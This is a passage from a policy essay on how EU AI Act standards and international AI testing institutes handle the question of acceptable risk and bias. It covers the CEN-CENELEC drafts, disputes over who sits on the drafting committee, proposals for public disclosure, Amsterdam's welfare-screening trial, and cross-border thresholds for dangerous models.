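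A provider can't set any limit it likes, because it has to document its risk management, and national authorities can order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or rights. However, a criterion can be far too lenient even if it is objective, in the sense that any two auditors would apply it in the same way.

Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a harmonised standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but it should also avoid interpreting the law. A standard on acceptable risk can hardly meet both conditions, because nobody can turn "acceptable" into a test with one clear result without interpreting it.

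### Whether a precaution is reasonably practicable

Safety engineers often decide when to stop reducing a risk by asking whether it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The test comes from British law. In 1949, in a case about a collapse that killed a miner, the Court of Appeal said an employer should weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble a precaution would take. The employer may omit the precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

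The calculation for injuries is fairly simple. Suppose a factory has 1,000 machines, each with a one in 10,000 chance per year of killing its operator. Over ten years, they would kill one operator on average. Fitting guards to all of them would halve the risk and so save half a life on average. If regulators value a life at €2 million, the benefit is €1 million. If they consider a cost grossly disproportionate once it exceeds three times the benefit, the factory must spend up to €3 million, or €3,000 per machine. It must fit a guard that costs €1,500 but need not fit one that costs €5,000. The value of a life and the factor of three are value choices, but regulators can make them once and apply them to every machine.

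Suppose a hiring tool rejects 40 qualified women a year whom it would have accepted as men. Better training data would cut this to 20 and cost €200,000 a year, or €10,000 for each wrongful rejection avoided. To decide whether that cost is grossly disproportionate, somebody has to put a price on a wrongful rejection. An economist could estimate the lost wages, but there is no accepted price for the insult of losing a job because of one's sex. The women may also never find out that they were wrongly rejected, so regulators cannot rely on complaints to show how common the harm is.

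The law creates a further obstacle, because the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that saving money cannot by itself justify discrimination. An employer can defend a neutral rule that disadvantages women if the rule is necessary for a legitimate aim, but the high cost of changing a rule does not by itself make it necessary. Reducing one kind of unfairness can also increase another, because measures of fairness conflict.

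Europeans have disagreed about the practicability test even for physical injury. The European Commission took the United Kingdom to court for limiting employers' safety duties to what was reasonably practicable, and lost in 2007. In 2012, the European edition of ISO 14971 noted that the test allows economic considerations, whereas EU law on medical devices required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible".

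The AI Act requires providers to reduce risks as far as is "technically feasible". An earlier draft required them to do so "as far as possible". In a 2023 article on that draft, Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino argued that a narrow reading of this requirement would be unworkable, because a developer can nearly always run one more test. They preferred a criterion of reasonableness, backed by guidance from regulators and input from the people affected.

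The CEN-CENELEC draft tells providers to consider the state of the art, which it describes as "what is currently and generally accepted as good practice". A company can therefore compare its tool with others on the market instead of putting a value on rights. But if every available tool disadvantages older applicants, a new one that disadvantages them just as much may look acceptable.

### The committee's work on bias

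CEN and CENELEC set up the committee responsible for these drafts, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021. The Commission formally requested the standards in 2023, before the Act passed. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) explains that part of the request concerned the data used to build AI systems. This part asked for procedures to detect bias and "proxy discrimination", in which a model uses something like a postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity.

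JTC 21 built on existing international standards, because the AI Act tells standards bodies to take account of them. By the time Davis and Schmidt wrote, it had approved two relevant documents, a report on data governance and a specification for treating unwanted bias that was taken over from ISO and IEC. Neither is a full standard, and Davis and Schmidt find that both avoid the question of what bias is. An international committee has good reason to avoid that question, since its members live under different discrimination laws.

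Adopting an international standard can also mean adopting a value choice. The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, could meet the EU AI Act's quality management requirements. It concluded that "risk" means fundamentally different things in the standard and the Act. In ISO's management standards, risk generally means the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually the organisation's own. In the Act, it refers to harm to people. If a company's hiring tool discriminates but the company is unlikely to get caught, the risk is small in ISO's sense but large in the Act's.

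In a revised draft of its request, published in January 2025, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to "gather relevant expertise" in fundamental rights and data protection, according to Davis and Schmidt. It also set clearer limits on definitions and references from other standards, so that the committee would not adopt ISO material that conflicts with the Act. The Commission adopted an amended request later that year. Davis and Schmidt welcome the change but doubt that it is enough, because AI has so many uses that a general standard on bias may be too vague to help, while a detailed one may not suit the variety of systems and social values.

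The committee's main text on the subject, the draft standard prEN 18283, has been in preparation since 2024. In February, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described it as covering bias that the provider or the organisation using the system does not intend, in line with their specifications. The summary in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, is slightly broader and says that the draft "includes" bias that the provider or the organisation using the system does not want.

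Some such wording is hard to avoid, because every useful model treats people differently. An insurer that charges new drivers more does so on purpose, and a standard needs to distinguish that from a mistake. But the wording makes what counts as bias depend heavily on the company's own specification. A lender might deliberately use postcodes because they predict defaults, knowing that they also correlate with ethnicity. Discrimination law would still apply, but a standard limited to unintended bias might barely cover the practice.

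### What has been published and what is late

The drafts have taken much longer than the Commission wanted. When about a dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. That October the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted measures that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional. To have the standards ready by the end of 2026, the boards asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes another measure, which lets a standard skip its final vote if the earlier public enquiry goes well. These measures save months, but they reduce both the number of people who can object and their opportunities to do so.

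The first enquiry concerned a draft standard for quality management, the procedures by which a company makes sure it follows the EU AI Act. In January 2026 the draft failed on both of the counts that CEN and CENELEC use, the number of national bodies in favour and the share of the population they represent. Participants sent 1,288 comments. A standard has to pass both counts, so the rule combines the principle of treating countries as equals with that of treating people as equals.

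The committee revised the text, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first published standard supporting the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the Official Journal cited the standard on 14 October, which gave it legal effect. Standards on procedures are probably easier to agree on than standards on outcomes, but they worry critics of auditing like Michael Power because a company can have excellent procedures and still make a discriminatory product.

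The standards on risk and bias were unfinished in early December 2026. The German comment period for the risk management draft closed on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). DIN's catalogue listed the public draft of the bias standard for November, so a final version is unlikely before 2027.

Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amendment postponed the duties for most high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The amendment did not change the duty to manage risks, so companies will still have to decide which risks are acceptable, even if the standard is unfinished.

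### Who writes the standards

The two available counts of JTC 21's members give conflicting results. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55 percent of 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9 percent from civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. In response, the Commission cites a 2025 survey in which more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities or universities, or were "independents".

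Both claims could be nearly right. The survey's majority combines four very different groups, and someone counted as independent may be a consultant. ETUC's newsletter reports that 146 of the 195 people eligible replied. If a bare majority of them, 74 people, belonged to the four groups and everyone who did not reply worked for industry, the four groups' true share would be 38 percent. Outsiders cannot check this, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

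Companies have a reasonable claim to a large role because, as the Commission points out, the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. Small businesses, trade unions, consumers and environmental groups also have representatives, partly funded by the EU, and the small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management.

However, attending meetings does not guarantee influence, because national standards bodies cast the votes. In a presentation to standards officials, ETUC (2026) said it would need 34 experts, one for each national member, to influence them all. It has a formal right to give an opinion, but described this right as having "limited teeth".

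In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in letting people read them. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the public should therefore know who drafts them, and complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, and that publishing working papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

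The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. The Ombudsman was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press for more openness. Reviewing the finished text is a safeguard against a bad standard, but it does less for people who might have proposed a different one, because by then the committee has chosen which options to write down.

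### Three ways to answer a value question

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford described the choices open to a standards committee in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024). The committee could answer the hard moral questions itself, for example by fixing how much worse a hiring tool may treat one group than another. Companies would then know what to do. But Laux and colleagues doubt that the committee has the democratic legitimacy to decide them, because its discussions are technical and tend to exclude the public.

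Alternatively, the committee could write down whatever consensus already exists. Laux and colleagues studied the history of one major standards organisation and found that it had usually done this. Standards bodies define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest, so a contested rule tends to become vaguer until nobody objects strongly. Laux and colleagues warn that a vague rule can create a false sense of safety. Developers or users end up answering the moral question themselves. The risk management draft is close to what Laux and colleagues predicted, because it lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable.

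They recommend "ethical disclosure by default" instead. A standard would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, so that the people with a legitimate claim to decide could do so locally, with the information they need. A city council, for example, could read how often a welfare system wrongly flags each group and decide whether to buy it. Providers would have less freedom to decide for everyone, and cities could reach different decisions.

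This is the most attractive of the three for societies with different values, but somebody still has to decide what companies disclose. Wachter and Mittelstadt had earlier worked with Chris Russell on a measure called conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the rejections with its share of the acceptances. It can make the comparison separately for people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having applied for the same job. The choice of what counts as relevant can change the result completely, as in this invented example:

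| | Women accepted | Men accepted | Women's share of acceptances | Women's share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical jobs | 30 of 150 | 10 of 50 | 75% | 75% |
| Technical jobs | 30 of 50 | 90 of 150 | 25% | 25% |
| All jobs | 60 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 38% | 58% |

Readers will suspect discrimination if they see only the last row, but not if they see the first two. Separate rows are fairer to the employer if women freely chose to apply for clerical jobs, but they hide the problem if the employer advertised the technical jobs mainly to men. A standard that required only one version would favour one of these readings before any local body saw the figures.

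The committee could require both. That would be much less demanding than setting a limit, and a mistake would be easier to correct, since critics could demand another figure. But the committee can't require every possible breakdown. European privacy law also restricts the collection of data on ethnicity and religion, and the AI Act lets providers use such data to correct bias only under strict conditions. Some groups may therefore be missing from the reports.

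### Whether local bodies could decide

Disclosure helps only if the people who receive it can act on it. A few employers in New York City have published bias audits of their hiring tools, but an applicant who reads one can do little except apply elsewhere.

Amsterdam had far more power over Smart Check, a system it developed to decide which welfare applications to investigate. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published an account of the project in 2025. The city tested the model for bias, found that it wrongly flagged too many people from migrant backgrounds, and reweighted the training data to correct this. It also consulted a council representing welfare recipients, which opposed the system. In a 2023 trial on real applications, the model was instead biased against Dutch citizens and women, and the city ended the project.

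This was arguably a success for local decision-making, because the city had the figures and the authority to act on them. But Amsterdam is a rich city that could pay for data scientists and outside advice, and it had built the system itself, so it did not depend on a supplier to disclose anything. A small town buying finished software would have neither advantage. The welfare recipients' council could only advise, so if the trial had gone better, the city could have kept the system even though the people being assessed did not want it.

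German law shows how a legislature can give a local body both power and expertise. Elected works councils, which represent a company's employees, can block new technology that monitors staff until the employer reaches an agreement with them. Since 2021 they have also been able to call in an expert, at the employer's expense, when they have to assess an AI system. They come close to being the local body that disclosure by default needs, at least for existing staff. But they answer to employees, and a biased hiring tool mostly harms applicants who are never hired.

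Local decisions may also differ for reasons that have little to do with values. A town might accept a system that its well-advised neighbour rejected, because its own council did not read the report. Laux and colleagues' proposal therefore needs money for expertise, a right to refuse and a way for outsiders to object. A standards body can write reporting requirements, but it cannot provide any of these.

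### An international network that measures

Government testing institutes have taken a similar approach, agreeing on how to measure AI and leaving others to judge whether it is safe. In November 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

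The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), which coordinates the network in 2026, summarised the network's discussions that February in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The summary reports agreement that evaluators should specify what a test is for before they design or run it. They should also publish their methods so that others can repeat the work, state how uncertain the results are, and report each evaluation separately with headline findings that a non-specialist can understand. Finally, they should consider different languages and cultures, because a model's safeguards may work differently from place to place.

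None of this sets a limit on how often a model may fail. The members did not agree on whether an evaluation should always start from a "risk model", a theory of how what it measures could lead to harm. They also left open how much evaluators should disclose, since a detailed account of a dangerous ability may help someone reproduce it.

The network completed its first guidance document in July. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document advises independent evaluators on defining objectives, choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting a model to show its full ability, and keeping proper records. This advice matters because if one institute gives a model more time or better tools than another does, the two can report different abilities for the same model and disagree for reasons unrelated to values. But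 AISI's account of the guidance mentions no threshold.

France's institute came closest to addressing the question in a separate article on working with limited resources. The institute advises evaluators to work out first which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. Evaluators can follow that advice only if the decision-maker has some threshold in mind. The network's methods therefore work best for governments that have already set a threshold, a step the network leaves out.

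### What the joint tests found

The members have also tested models together. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes their largest multilingual exercise, which Singapore led in 2025. Institutes from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. People and a language model each judged the answers.

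The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The language model's reliability as a judge also varied, so automatic grading could mislead a developer about which languages were safe. The participants concluded that such tests need translations adapted to local culture and clearer instructions for human raters.

This is the evidence about other languages that Country A wanted in the hypothetical audit. A government can accept that a safeguard fails in Telugu without changing its values. The exercise was about methods as much as models, and it covered only two models, so it cannot show how AI systems in general behave. Newer models may also have smaller gaps between languages.

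The choice of harms made cooperation easier, because every participating government has laws on crime, privacy and intellectual property, though the details differ. The institutes did not test how models handle insults to religion or criticism of a head of state, where they would probably have disagreed about which answers were failures. A later joint exercise on AI agents covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, which are similarly uncontroversial. It also concentrated on how to run the tests.

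### Common methods or a common minimum

The network's approach suggests a general arrangement in which countries share methods but set their own thresholds. An institute could test a model once and publish the results by language and type of harm. Country B could then leave out mockery of politicians and Country C could accept a higher failure rate, as both did in the hypothetical audit. Neither would have to repeat the tests or pretend that its objection was scientific. A new government could also change its country's threshold without discarding the measurements.

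A threshold matters only if a developer will change its product to meet it, and a company may leave a small market rather than retrain a model. Large markets can then set the limit for everyone else. Shared methods also involve value choices, because someone has to decide which harms to test first. The network's members are mostly rich countries and do not include China or India.

The stronger objection concerns harms that cross borders. Suppose that for the world as a whole, releasing a dangerous system would be 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Governments acting together should then block any system with more than a 0.1 percent chance of disaster, according to the threshold formula. But a country whose people would suffer 5 percent of the harm and enjoy nearly all of the benefits faces a ratio of only 50 to 1. If it considers only its own people, its threshold is 2 percent,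 20 times as high, so it would release a system with a 1 percent chance of disaster even if its citizens had the same values as everyone else.

Neither more accurate measurement nor respect for local values would correct this, because the foreigners who bear most of the risk have no vote on the threshold. This is a good argument for a binding minimum for all countries when a model could help someone start a pandemic or attack computers anywhere in the world. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot's jokes about politicians, because any harm they do is mostly domestic.

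Aviation is a partial model for AI standards. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries must recognise one another's certificates of airworthiness if these meet agreed minimum standards. A country can depart from a standard if it gives notice, but others may then refuse its aircraft. Countries therefore meet the minimum largely because their planes need permission to land abroad. Governments can similarly keep an AI service out of their markets, but this does not protect them from a pathogen someone developed with it abroad. No one can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

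A common minimum would also be hard to change if governments set it badly. They might set it so low that it excluded almost nothing, or so high that poorer countries lost useful systems because of dangers that mainly worry richer ones. Codex's vote on ractopamine shows how little a narrow majority can achieve when the losing side keeps its own rules. A minimum for AI would need the consent of the countries that build the most capable models, including China, and some way to check that they comply.

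American and Chinese documents frame the danger of chemical weapons differently, so without common methods the two governments could agree to allow no more than a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe and still reach opposite verdicts on the same model. The network's technical work could help prevent that, but the network would first have to bring in Chinese testers. Waiting for perfect methods is also risky, because developers keep releasing more capable models. Governments could begin with a narrow rule that requires less measurement, such as a ban on releasing a model's weights until outside testers have checked whether it can help someone make biological weapons. They would still have to agree on who those testers are and what result should stop the release.
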